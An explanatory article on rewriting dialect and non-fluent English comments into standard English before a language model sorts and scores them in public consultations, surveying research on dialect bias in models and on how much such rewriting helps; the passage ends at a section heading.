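# Rewriting participants' comments into standard English before a language model processes them

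## Why anyone would rewrite participants' comments

Normalisation means rewriting a person's comment into standard English before a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to process and produce language, works on it. Public consultations make it attractive. A city council might propose changes to its bus network and receive eight thousand comments, more than its staff can read closely. A language model could then group the comments by theme, label each as for or against the changes, score each for how much it adds to the argument, and draft the summary for councillors.

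A rewriter, which may be a person, a program or another language model, would first turn each comment into standard English. The downstream model would then sort, score and summarise the rewritten comments.

Suppose a resident who speaks African American English (AAE) writes "the 14 be late", which in AAE means that the number 14 bus is regularly late. A downstream model could misread this as a report of one late bus and file it with the one-off complaints, so that the summary understates a standing problem. Or it could file the comment correctly, under reliability, but give it two out of five when a neighbour's "the 14 is always late" gets three. This second error is prejudice, because the model marks the writer down for the form of the comment. Both errors produce a dialect gap, a difference in the model's results between a dialect text and a standard English text with the same meaning.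 Normalisation is a proposal for closing that gap.

The bus comment is a made-up example. The relevant studies used tweets, exam questions, pupils' maths answers, essays and requests for writing help, not consultation replies. In a consultation, the model judges what somebody wrote by labelling or scoring it. Much of the research instead measures how well the model answers a question written in dialect or halting English. A model that answers such questions worse may well have misread them, but its answers don't directly show what score it would give the person who asked.

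### Dialect, non-fluent writing and register

Standard English is the variety that schools teach and readers expect in official writing. It is one of several varieties of English, and it differs between countries. A dialect is a variety that a region or social group uses, with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary. African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak, is the dialect researchers have studied most.

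AAE has its own rules, which a speaker can break, so a sentence in AAE is not a failed attempt at a standard one. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025), in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, give the pair "She busy" and "She be busy". The first means that she is busy now, the second that she is busy all the time, and a speaker who swapped them would say something false. Standard English needs an adverb to make the same distinction. Negative concord, another feature of AAE, as in "He didn't do no homework", also occurs in many languages and in the speech of many white Southerners. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, warn that current models may call "He be working" grammatical but wrongly explain it as a relaxed form of standard English.

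Non-fluent text comes from writers who are still learning English or have little practice writing it, and its departures from the standard need not follow any shared grammar. It can look identical to dialect. "She want harder problems" is regular AAE, in which the verb takes no -s. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) includes an imitation of beginner's English in which a foreign friend "want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The same -s is missing, but no community's grammar accounts for its absence, and a real learner might include it in the next line. Restoring the -s does no harm in either case, but treating "be late" as a similar slip would change what the resident told the council.

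Register, the level of formality and the style that suit a situation, varies within every dialect. "Gonna be late again lol" is casual standard English, and an AAE speaker can write formally in AAE. Much of the evidence comes from tweets, where dialect grammar appears alongside slang, abbreviations and capitals, so a low score may be partly due to these rather than to dialect.

### Misreading

Models see very little African American English (AAE) in training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and cites earlier work in which models routinely distorted the sentiment of AAE text. The errors can be small. In an example from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 were asked to put a tweet that opens "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone" into standard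 English. Both wrote that Red "left", but the tweet could just as well mean that Red had died or been arrested.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues tested whether language models answer less accurately when questions are written in African American English (AAE). They had a language model convert 2,850 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic knowledge and 1,333 logic questions into AAE, using eleven grammatical features, and gave both versions to seven models. Every model did worse on the AAE version. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities, but only from 63.8% to 62.0% in logic. Some of the fall may come from the conversion itself. When the researchers turned the questions back into standard English, they put the match in meaning at 93.7%, so a few questions had probably lost some of their meaning. All seven models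 are also old by now.

For people still learning English, the largest test is FABLE, a dataset that Zhou, Lin and Jurgens published in September 2026. It too tests how well models answer. They started with about 174,000 real requests for help with writing, in English and Chinese, and had a model translate the Chinese ones into English of deliberately uneven quality. The instructions for each translation set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on each of five dimensions taken from a rubric for marking second-language essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (meaning grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and the like). This produced 190,911 prompts. Thirty-four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered a sample of 5,000. Another model, which was given a fluent translation of each request, graded the answers out of five.

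A one-point rise in a fluency dimension went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, depending on the dimension. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of only about 0.21 points. Three points on the dimension with the largest effect would therefore be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in model size.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens's results only partly support their conclusion that discourse and vocabulary drive the disparity more than surface mistakes do. The results on the style of the answers fit it, since models mirrored a request's weak organisation or thin vocabulary but did not copy its misspellings. The results on quality fit less well. Content and mechanics mattered most, while vocabulary and grammar mattered less, and they left organisation out of the calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. In a separate comparison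 of requests with similar meaning, organisation made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly worse answers.

If those figures carry over to consultations, correcting a comment's spelling and punctuation might help the downstream model, but correcting its grammar might do little. A rewriter cannot improve content, which in the rubric covers relevance and the development of ideas, without adding ideas that the participant did not have. The learners in FABLE are also simulated, all with Chinese as their first language, and the grading model's scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55).

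### Prejudice

The central experiment on prejudice is by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, and it concerns judging. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the character of the speakers. In the version for language models, the researchers place a text in a frame such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and read off the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, for example "lazy" or "intelligent". They do this once with an AAE tweet and once with its standard English translation. For an adjective x, the comparison comes to

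log P(x | AAE text) − log P(x | standard English text),

averaged over many texts. A positive result means that the model ties the adjective more closely to the AAE speaker. One of the 2,019 pairs begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", against "I am so happy". Nothing in the frame mentions race, and since the paired texts mean the same, the difference has to come from the dialect. A second set of texts that did not match in meaning, which is closer to real use, gave broadly the same results.

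The team tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which American students had also picked for African Americans in surveys in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations were more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people. The same models produced much more favourable adjectives when the questions explicitly named African Americans.

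The pattern extended to decisions. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. They associated psychologist, professor and economist least with AAE, and cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they associated with it most. In imaginary trials where a tweet-length text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. The tasks are deliberately artificial, so that the models have to rely on the form of the text.

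Larger models were better at processing AAE but showed more covert prejudice. A model that misreads dialect less can therefore be more prejudiced against it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites a similar result from Fleisig and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 understood non-standard varieties better than its predecessor did, but that its replies were more stereotyping by 18 percentage points. Hofmann and colleagues found that each AAE feature they examined evoked the stereotypes, and that denser use of these features strengthened them. Neither random noise in the text nor other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could explain the effect. The models were reacting to AAE in particular, so the finding does not automatically apply to a learner's mistakes.

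Training with human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, improved what the models wrote when African Americans were explicitly named, but it did not significantly change the covert associations.

Later models still show a modest bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 rate the same 2,019 pairs on twelve traits from 1 to 5. AAE tweets scored lower on the good traits and higher on the bad ones. Most gaps were small to moderate, and they grew when the model received both versions side by side. Articulation had one of the widest gaps, at around 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Here the models rated the tweets rather than their authors, which is closer to what a council would ask for. "Articulate" is also uncomfortably close in meaning to "well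 argued".

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models in September 2026 on sentences in AAE, Nigerian Pidgin, Nigerian Standard English and standard American English, with adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or flatmate might use. Negative adjectives rose for AAE and Pidgin compared with standard American English. The effects were small (0.18 and 0.12 standard deviations) and only modestly larger than those from a meaningless contrast between people who like red and people who like blue. Nigerian Standard English attracted fewer negative adjectives than the American standard did, so the models were not simply penalising anything Nigerian. The Pidgin result is harder to call prejudice, because "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount and several favourable adjectives rose too. It looks more like the models misunderstood the Pidgin than like a settled stereotype. A language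 model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

The problem also occurs in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias against dialect speakers in all ten models it tested. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave those speakers jobs that require less education.

### Marks for essays and answers

Scoring is the task in this literature closest to what a consultation model does. In *Language Models and Dialect Differences*, Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano (2025) studied how GPT-4 scored essays with and without AAE features. According to Siedahmed and colleagues' account of that study and its follow-up, the model reacted more strongly to AAE in a good essay than to the clumsy syntax and weak word choice of a bad one, though it was slightly less biased than human markers. The same model also misidentified parts of speech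 when giving feedback.

Siedahmed and colleagues themselves found no such penalty in mathematics. GPT-4o scored 394 pupils' written explanations from 0 to 4, once as the pupils wrote them and once with a single AAE feature changed to standard English. The average scores differed by 0.02 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This tested normalisation only mildly, because most of the "standard" versions still contained other dialect features or typing errors. Grammar may also influence a marker less when it is checking whether the mathematics is correct than when it is judging the quality of the prose. A consultation could resemble either task, depending on what the council asks the model to score.

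*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's draft replies during its training. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts than on mainstream English ones, and frequently scored the AAE version lower.

Evidence on how models judge learners' writing is thinner. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) kept the content of 180 student responses constant while introducing grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two models marked essays down for all three, even when instructed not to. The penalty for informal language would also affect fluent native speakers who write casually. The study is small, and its effect sizes range from medium to implausibly large.

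Larger studies of real learners are harder to interpret. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) covers 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, and the model's scores varied with the writer's first language even within a single proficiency band. The researchers could not tell whether this was bias or a real difference in skill within the broad bands. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, also found that language models gave English learners different scores than human raters did, though the differences were subtler than those of an older scoring system. The quality of the English is part of what a language test is supposed to measure, but it should not affect how a council weighs comments about its buses.

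How much rewriting helps depends on whether the problem is prejudice or misreading. A faithful rewrite counters prejudice by removing the features that trigger the lower score, much like covering the names on exam scripts, although a rewrite that leaves half of those features in place would probably leave part of the penalty too. Misreading is harder to fix. If the rewriter is itself a language model, it has to read the dialect correctly before it can rewrite it, and it has had the same limited training in AAE. It can turn "The 14 be late" into "the 14 is late", which is good standard English, so neither the downstream model nor the councillors would have any reason to suspect that the resident meant it is late every morning.

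## How the rewriting is done

A council normalising comments about buses would have to decide which comments to rewrite, which variety of standard English to use and how much of each comment to change. It would then run the rewriter and either keep or delete the originals.

### Which comments to rewrite

Rewriting only the comments in dialect or non-fluent English would leave most participants' words unchanged. However, staff who rely on a model probably don't have time to find those comments by reading all eight thousand, so a program has to detect the dialect, and language models are poor at this.

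*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models recognise varieties of English. The researchers generated conversations between a user and a chatbot in American English and had models convert them into Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English, following rules that native linguists had checked. In the resulting test, DialectLLM-Bench, a model has to pick the right variety from a list. The best models were right about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised 33% of the Canadian conversations and called another 31% American, while Qwen3-235B called 69% of them American. Models also tended to mistake Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British.

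Mistaking Canadian English for American would rarely matter in a comment about buses. Mistaking Irish English for ordinary British English is more worrying, because a comment like "the 14 does be late", which means that the bus is regularly late, might not be rewritten.

The benchmark covers neither AAE nor learners' English, its conversations are synthetic, and newer models may do better. Real text was no easier for the one small model that Oh and colleagues tested on it. The model identified the variety of English in 38.9% of passages from an international collection, and in 58.3% after training on the generated conversations. Short texts are also hard to identify because they often contain nothing that distinguishes one variety from another, and many consultation comments are only a sentence or two long.

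Rewriting every comment removes the need to detect which ones are in dialect or non-fluent English, but it exposes all of them to the rewriter's mistakes. Suppose that 800 of the 8,000 comments are in dialect or non-fluent English, and that the rewriter distorts 3% of what it rewrites. If the council rewrites everything, the rewriter distorts about 240 comments, including about 216 that were already in standard English. If the council instead uses a detector that finds 70% of the 800 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the rewriter handles 920 comments and distorts about 28. However, the detector misses 240 dialect or non-fluent comments, and 360 of the 920 it flags didn't need rewriting.

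These rates are invented, and a real rewriter would probably distort dialect more often than standard English. But they show that the choice depends on the rewriter's error rate, so a council that doesn't know this rate has no good basis for rewriting everything.

### Which standard English to aim for

In *What to do about bad language on the internet*, a review of how researchers were cleaning up tweets, Eisenstein (2013) asked, "Whose norm are we targeting?" He wondered whether "flvr" should become "flavor" or "flavour". He also pointed to a dataset that corrected "ain" to "ain't" but did not replace "ain't" with a standard form, although the word would be unlikely to appear in the *Wall Street Journal* outside a quotation.

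Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, argued that what language technology treats as standard is mostly a historical accident. Researchers built their tools on newspaper text because they had plenty of it. She suggested that if the field had started later, social media might count as standard and the clipped language of headlines as non-standard.

Differences in vocabulary between national standards can mislead a council, though differences in spelling are harmless. Oh and colleagues give the example of a British shopper who asks for red pants, meaning underwear, and would get trousers from a model that assumed American English. Similarly, a British resident who complains that "cars park on the pavement" means that they block the footway, but in American English the pavement can be the road surface, where cars are supposed to be.

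A British council should therefore name British English in its instructions and check the result, since models don't always produce the requested variety accurately. When Oh and colleagues had models write Australian English, the models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine", though Australians say "eggplant". The models also put British spellings into Philippine English, which follows American spelling. Some people object on political grounds to choosing any single norm, however accurately the rewriter follows it.

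### How deep the rewriting goes

This invented comment is in AAE: "my mama dont drive an the 14 be late, she finna lose her job. they aint tell nobody nothin bout no cuts. put mo buses on". A rewriter can edit it at any of four levels, each of which includes the changes above it in the table.

| Depth | The comment after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | My mama don't drive and the 14 be late. She finna lose her job. They ain't tell nobody nothing about no cuts. Put more buses on. |
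| Grammar | My mama doesn't drive and the 14 is always late. She's finna lose her job. They didn't tell anybody anything about any cuts. Put more buses on. |
| Vocabulary | My mother doesn't drive and the 14 is always late. She's about to lose her job. They didn't tell anybody anything about any cuts. Put more buses on. |
| Order and linking of ideas | The council should put more buses on route 14. It is always late and, because my mother doesn't drive, she is about to lose her job. The council didn't tell anybody about the cuts. |

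Correcting the spelling leaves every word and construction in place, but correcting the grammar requires choosing an adverb to replace the habitual "be". "Always" is a little too strong, and "often" may be too weak. The vocabulary also involves choices. "Finna" (from "fixing to") becomes "about to", though "going to" would also be possible and sounds less urgent. "Mama" doesn't have to change, since standard English has the word too.

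Reordering changes much more. The request now comes before the mention of the mother, and "because" makes explicit a connection that the resident left implied. "They" has become the council, though the resident may have meant the bus company, and the extra buses are now for route 14, which the resident never specified. A downstream model that scores arguments might well give this version a higher mark, but part of that mark would be for the rewriter's work.

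In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) divide variation in text along similar lines and explain why spelling alone can cause a language model to make mistakes. A model breaks text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Coffee" is a single token, but the misspelling "cofee" breaks into "co", "fe" and "e", which the model has to link to the meaning of "coffee".

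In their experiments with BERT, a small, old model, extra training on respelled text soon stopped helping, but extra training on text with new words or meanings helped a great deal. If larger models behave the same way, it makes sense for a rewriter to correct spelling but leave unfamiliar vocabulary for the downstream model to learn. This would also fit Zhou, Lin and Jurgens's finding that spelling and punctuation affected the quality of a model's answers more than grammar did.

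Researchers who build grammar-correction software distinguish minimal edits, which change only what breaks a rule, from fluency edits, which also change whatever a native speaker would find awkward. Suppose a learner writes "I am live near the stop since ten years and the noise make me not sleep." Minimal edits give "I have lived near the stop for ten years and the noise makes me not sleep." A fluency edit might end with "the noise keeps me awake at night", which reads better but adds "at night", a detail the writer never mentioned. The writer could be a nurse who sleeps during the day and is kept awake by daytime buses.

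Minimal edits are the safer default for comments by non-fluent writers. They are less safe for comments in dialect, because they treat the dialect as a mistake to correct. For example, the smallest edit to "the 14 be late" changes "be" to "is", which loses the resident's meaning that the 14 is usually late.

### From word lists to prompts

Normalisation began as a fix for software that researchers had built on newspaper text. According to Eisenstein, a program for labelling parts of speech fell from 97% accuracy on the *Wall Street Journal* to 85% on Twitter, and the score of a program for finding names fell from 86% to 44%. Researchers could adapt the software to the text or change the text to suit the software. *Multimodular Text Normalization of Dutch User-Generated Content* argues that changing the text is more practical because researchers would have to adapt every program separately,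 whereas standard tools can all use normalised text. Plank notes that researchers can also do the opposite and add irregularities to the training data until it resembles the expected input.

Early systems mostly worked word by word. One common method, the noisy-channel model, treats an odd word as a standard word that got garbled on the way. For each odd word s it chooses the standard word t that maximises

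P(t) × P(s | t),

where P(t) is the probability of the standard word in that position and P(s | t) is the probability that somebody who meant t would type s. This is a good way of turning "mornin" into "morning". A system that looks only for odd words will leave "the 14 be late" exactly as it is, because every word in it is already standard.

Eisenstein thought that such systems changed both too little and too much. The dataset that stopped at "ain't" allowed only one-for-one replacements, so it left "imma" unchanged because "I'm going to" is more than one word. Changing "bro" to "brother" at the end of an insult about someone's website would confuse readers, because "brother" can also mean a sibling or a monk.

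He also rejected the premise that writers start from a standard sentence and garble it. He cited a study that found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who used non-standard words in text messages and people who didn't. Many of those writers could have used the standard form but chose not to.

*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) describes a much narrower method that changes only inflections, the forms of a word that mark such things as tense and number. It replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its dictionary form plus a symbol for the grammar, so "took" becomes "take" and a past-tense symbol. The downstream model then trains on text in this form. "She wants" and "She want" now contain the same verb and can differ only in the symbols.

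With BERT, the encoding barely changed question-answering scores on ordinary text (74.5 against 74.6). On text whose inflections a program had altered to cause errors, the encoding raised scores from 61.4 to 71.3. Tan and colleagues had no suitable tasks in real dialect, so they measured how uncertain the model was when it predicted hidden words in interviews with African Americans and in posts from a Singapore forum. With the encoding, the model's uncertainty was between 50% and 65% of the ordinary model's, without any training on either dialect. These results are encouraging, but predicting a missing word is a different task from judging a comment.

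In a further test, Tan and colleagues replaced all the grammar symbols with one meaningless placeholder and translated English into German. Scores for overlap with a human translation rose from 17.8 to 20.9 for text altered to contain unfamiliar forms, but fell from 29.6 to 28.1 for ordinary text. Removing the grammar reduced the damage from unfamiliar forms, but it also removed the information that familiar forms give the model.

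With the symbols, "is" becomes "be" plus a symbol, while the AAE "be" stays as it is. This keeps the two forms distinct, but nothing teaches the model what "be" means without a symbol. A council could not easily use the method, because it requires retraining the downstream model.

More recent systems rewrite whole sentences, much as a translation program would. *ViDia2Std* (2026), for instance, uses a trained model to turn dialectal Vietnamese into standard Vietnamese before a second system translates it into English. Training such a model requires many pairs of dialect and standard sentences. A general language model can be prompted to do the same job without them, but *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) reports that Alam and Anastasopoulos got poor results when they prompted models without examples.

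A council would most likely use a prompt, because anyone can write one. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025) use a model to rewrite questions about privacy policies before another model answers them. They instruct the first model to act as an expert linguist, give it brief notes on the dialect, and ask for "clear, Standard American English" that is "easily understandable to a general audience". They don't limit how much it may change, so a model could alter vocabulary and order as well as grammar and still follow the instruction to be "clear".

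The notes are also a weak point. Several lines cover pronunciation, which is little help with written questions. The notes on Indian English give "I am knowing" as an example of a habitual action, though knowing is not a habitual action. Klisura and colleagues also knew which notes to supply, because they had used software to generate the questions in each dialect. A council would still have to detect the dialect first.

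*Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for Greek. Fixed rules first replace letter sequences that differ between the standard and each of three dialect groups. A language model then gets the result, along with the region's name, a few worked examples, and an instruction to change only the dialect and keep the style. The models still tended to replace words that exist in both the dialect and the standard, so the researchers told them to change a word only if the standard lacks it. In the bus comment, that rule would keep "mama" and replace "finna". This tendency is also a reason for caution about rewriting everybody's comments, since a model that replaces standard words in dialect comments would probably do the same in standard ones.

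### Whether to keep the original

Storing eight thousand original comments costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to delete them. But analysts who see only the rewritten versions are unlikely to search an archive for the originals. Linking each rewritten comment to its original would at least let a councillor see what the participant wrote when a comment is surprising.

The council also has to decide which version to quote. A summary that quotes the rewritten sentence attributes words to a resident who never wrote them.

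### What consultation tools do at present

The UK government is developing a tool called Consult for its own departments. *Consult*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes software that extracts patterns and topics from responses and turns them into dashboards for policy makers. According to the summary of *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, which builds the tool, Consult generates themes for each question and then matches responses to them.

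Neither description includes a step that rewrites responses, but the responses may still be edited before they reach the model. Analysts often correct mistakes during routine data cleaning and may not think of it as rewriting.

The evaluation used a consultation on disability benefits and employment support, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult's matches agreed with the reviewers' matches more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another. This is a good result overall, but an average over so many responses could easily hide a dialect gap affecting a small share of them. *Consult* (2026), a government notice from July, gives 2027 as the date for the full rollout across departments, so there is still time to look for such a gap.

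Participants in Polis, an online platform for public discussion, vote on one another's short statements. In its basic form, the software groups people by their votes and ignores the wording of the statements, so it depends less on how accurately a language model interprets text. Dialect can still matter, because other participants have to read a statement before they vote on it.

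## Does rewriting reduce the downstream model's bias?

Rewriting a comment does not change the downstream model. A model that marks down "the 14 be late" will still do so whenever the rewriter misses such a comment. For this reason, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) objects that translating AAE into standard English erases the dialect without reducing the bias against it. A council might accept that if its results were fairer, but to find out whether they are, it has to decide which comparison to make.

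### Measuring the gap before and after

Let d be a comment in dialect, s a standard English comment with the same meaning, and f the downstream model's result, such as a score out of five. The dialect gap before any rewriting is

f(s) − f(d).

Now add a rewriter, r, so that r(d) is the rewritten version of the dialect comment. If the council rewrites only the dialect comments, the gap becomes

f(s) − f(r(d)).

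If it rewrites everything, the gap becomes

f(r(s)) − f(r(d)).

If a rewriter turned d into exactly s, the gap under the first policy would be zero, however biased the downstream model was. Real rewriters produce text that differs slightly from s. The rewritten text may lose some of the meaning, and it may be more polished than ordinary people's writing.

In the earlier example, the neighbour's "the 14 is always late" scored three out of five and the resident's "the 14 be late" scored two. The rewriter turns the resident's comment into "I would like to report that the number 14 bus is late", and the downstream model, which scores polished sentences higher, gives it three. The gap is now zero, but the rewrite has lost the point that the bus is regularly late, and the polish has made up for that loss in the score. If the polished version had scored four, the gap would be minus one, and the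 neighbour would be at a disadvantage for having written plain standard English without help.

If every comment is rewritten, the neighbour's is too. It might become "I would like to report that the number 14 bus is always late" and score four, which would bring back the gap of one and show that the resident's comment lost something when it was rewritten. But this policy can still miss such losses. A rewriter that reduced every comment to the same bland sentence would also produce a gap of zero, because it would remove the differences that the scores should reflect.

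It therefore helps to have all four results. The part of the improvement that is specific to dialect is

[f(r(d)) − f(d)] − [f(r(s)) − f(s)].

The first bracket is how much the dialect comment gains from rewriting. The second is how much a standard English comment gains, although it had no dialect to correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives how much the gap shrinks when the council rewrites every comment.

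### Rewritten questions about privacy policies

Klisura and colleagues report enough results to do this calculation. They measured question answering, where a higher score simply means more correct answers. Their main dataset, PrivacyQA, has 1,750 questions about the privacy policies of 35 mobile apps. The model sees a question and a sentence from the policy, and decides whether the sentence answers the question. Its score is

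F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the sentences it accepts that really are answers, and R is the share of the real answers that it accepts. A perfect score is 1.

The dialect questions came from Multi-VALUE, a program that imitates 50 dialects by applying 189 grammatical rules to standard English. The main results cover standard American English and the five dialects on which the unaided models did worst: rural AAE, Jamaican English, Aboriginal English, Welsh English and the dialect of South West England.

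The rewriter translates the dialect question and also checks the answer. The answering model, which is instructed to act as a privacy expert, responds to the translated question. The rewriter then compares the response with the original dialect question and can send the answer back for revision up to twice. Klisura and colleagues compared this system with a single model that received the dialect question directly, and ran both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

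| Model | Worked examples | Standard English score, before and after | Largest gap between two varieties, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | .394 → .601 | .093 → .025 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | .605 → .611 | .058 → .019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | .469 → .549 | .144 → .029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | .546 → .555 | .100 → .033 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled version) | No | .532 → .582 | .037 → .017 |
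| DeepSeek-R1 (14B distilled version) | Yes | .581 → .533 | .064 → .073 |

The largest gap fell by almost three quarters (first row), but only about a fifth of the dialects' average improvement was specific to dialect. The five dialects gained .261 on average, while standard English, which needed no translation, gained .207, a difference of about .054. The rest of the dialects' improvement probably came from the expert instructions and the second look at the answer, which would help anybody.

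The second row is better evidence, although its numbers are less striking. Worked examples alone had already brought GPT-4o-mini to .605 on standard English. The full system added only .006 for standard English but an average of .039 for the five dialects. Nearly all of the dialects' gain was therefore specific to dialect, and the largest gap still fell by two thirds.

In the last row, rewriting widened the gap. Standard English's score fell by .048 while rural AAE's rose from .549 to .606, which left standard English with the lowest score of the six varieties. A council with that result would have moved the disadvantage from one group of residents to another.

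PolicyQA, a second dataset, asks the model to answer a question by picking out the exact words from a website's policy. The largest gap shrank in all six comparisons on this dataset. For GPT-4o-mini without examples, it fell from .029 to .020, while the standard English score rose from .352 to .464. In one of the DeepSeek comparisons, it barely changed, from .033 to .032. The choice of dialects may also make the system look slightly more effective than it is. Low scores are partly due to chance, so the five lowest-scoring dialects would probably have improved a little on a second attempt anyway.

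### What one pass of rewriting achieves

A council that rewrote comments in standard English and passed them on would be using only the first half of this system. Klisura and colleagues measured that half separately with GPT-4o-mini, averaging over all the dialects they generated. On PrivacyQA without worked examples, one pass of translation and answering scored .53, which rose to .59 after the rewriter checked the answer against the original question. With examples, the score rose from .58 to .61. The gains on PolicyQA were smaller, at .02 without examples and .01 with them.

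The checking model also introduced some errors. Without examples, it overrode the first answer in 23% of cases. Of these interventions, 63% corrected a mistake and 24% introduced one, or about 146 answers corrected and 55 made wrong per thousand questions. With examples, it intervened more often, in 32% of cases, and 72% of the interventions helped while 19% hurt.

The notes on each dialect mattered most when nobody checked the answer. When Klisura and colleagues removed them and told the rewriter only that it was an expert in English dialects, the first-pass score fell from .577 to .521, below the .560 of the best single model without rewriting. After checking, the scores were close, at .597 with the notes and .589 without them. A council that cannot tell which dialect a comment is in would find it easiest to use a general instruction and a single pass, but in this test that did worse than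 leaving the questions unchanged.

The check would be simple enough to add to a consultation. After the downstream model labels a rewritten comment a "one-off complaint", another model could compare that label with the resident's own words. This might well catch a misreading, provided the checking model interprets "be late" more accurately than the rewriter did.

Checking against the original comment is riskier when a model is scoring, because it exposes the model to the dialect again. If the bias comes from prejudice against the dialect, the original wording triggers it, and the gaps that Kondapally and colleagues measured grew when the model was given both versions. A council could reasonably use the original to check which theme a comment belongs to, but withhold it from any model that scores the quality of the argument.

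Klisura and colleagues acknowledge that dialect generated by rules may miss much of how people write. It probably also makes the rewriter's task easier, because each dialect question began as a standard English question and the rewriter only has to undo some regular changes to grammar. The resident's comment about the bus wasn't converted from standard English, so there is no original for a rewriter to recover.

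### Questions that AAE speakers wrote

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, built a harder test called ReDial. They hired 13 AAE speakers to put 1,216 questions on programming, logic, mathematics and planning into their own dialect, keeping every number and condition. Other speakers checked that the results sounded natural. The questions are still rewordings of existing ones, but people did the rewording.

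GPT-4o answered 83.2% of the standard questions correctly and 71.6% of the AAE ones. About four fifths of that drop came from the planning questions, which list steps and ask for the shortest time in which somebody could finish them all. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2% on these questions but barely fell in mathematics. Asking the models to reason step by step shrank GPT-4o's overall gap from 11.6 points to 4.3 but widened GPT-4's from 6.7 to 11.5, so it does not reliably reduce the gap.

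Lin and colleagues then tried the simplest form of normalisation. They added a sentence to every prompt telling the model to rephrase the question in standard English before answering. Scores on the AAE questions generally rose, but they stayed below the models' scores on the standard English questions without rephrasing. The 2024 version of the paper shows these results only in a bar chart and doesn't give the exact size of the remaining gap.

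They compare the scores on original standard-English questions with those on rephrased dialect questions, f(s) − f(r(d)), which favours rewriting. To the researchers' surprise, rephrasing also tended to raise the scores on questions that were already in standard English. Where it did, the gap between the two rephrased versions, f(r(s)) − f(r(d)), must be larger than the one they plotted. The first row of Klisura and colleagues' results shows the same pattern. Rephrasing a question seems to help a model whatever variety the question started in.

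The two experiments aren't strictly comparable. In ReDial, the same model rephrased and answered the question in one reply, with the original question still in its context, whereas Klisura and colleagues passed the translated question to a second role with its own instructions. Replies in ReDial also became longer, especially those from GPT-4o and GPT-4. Since providers charge by length, an AAE speaker would pay more for an answer that was still less reliable.

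Lin and colleagues examined GPT-4o's remaining mistakes in mathematics. One question asked for the age difference between James and his cousin, given a relation between their ages in eight years' time. GPT-4o rephrased it to ask how old the cousin is now. The new question is in standard English and has a definite answer, but it differs from the original. Rewriting could similarly turn a comment about the wait between buses into one about the length of the journey, and the altered comment would look just as sensible in the council's summary.

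Other mistakes happened after the rephrasing. In one question, a series has 8 books and 10 films, and the task is to work out how many more films than books there are. The question also includes the irrelevant detail that somebody had read 19 books and watched 61 films. GPT-4o ignored those figures when the question came in standard English, but not after it had standardised the AAE version. In another case, it set up an equation, stopped, and gave "30x + 255" as its answer. A council that compared each rewrite with its original would have found the mistake about the cousin but not these.

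### How much of the trouble is grammar

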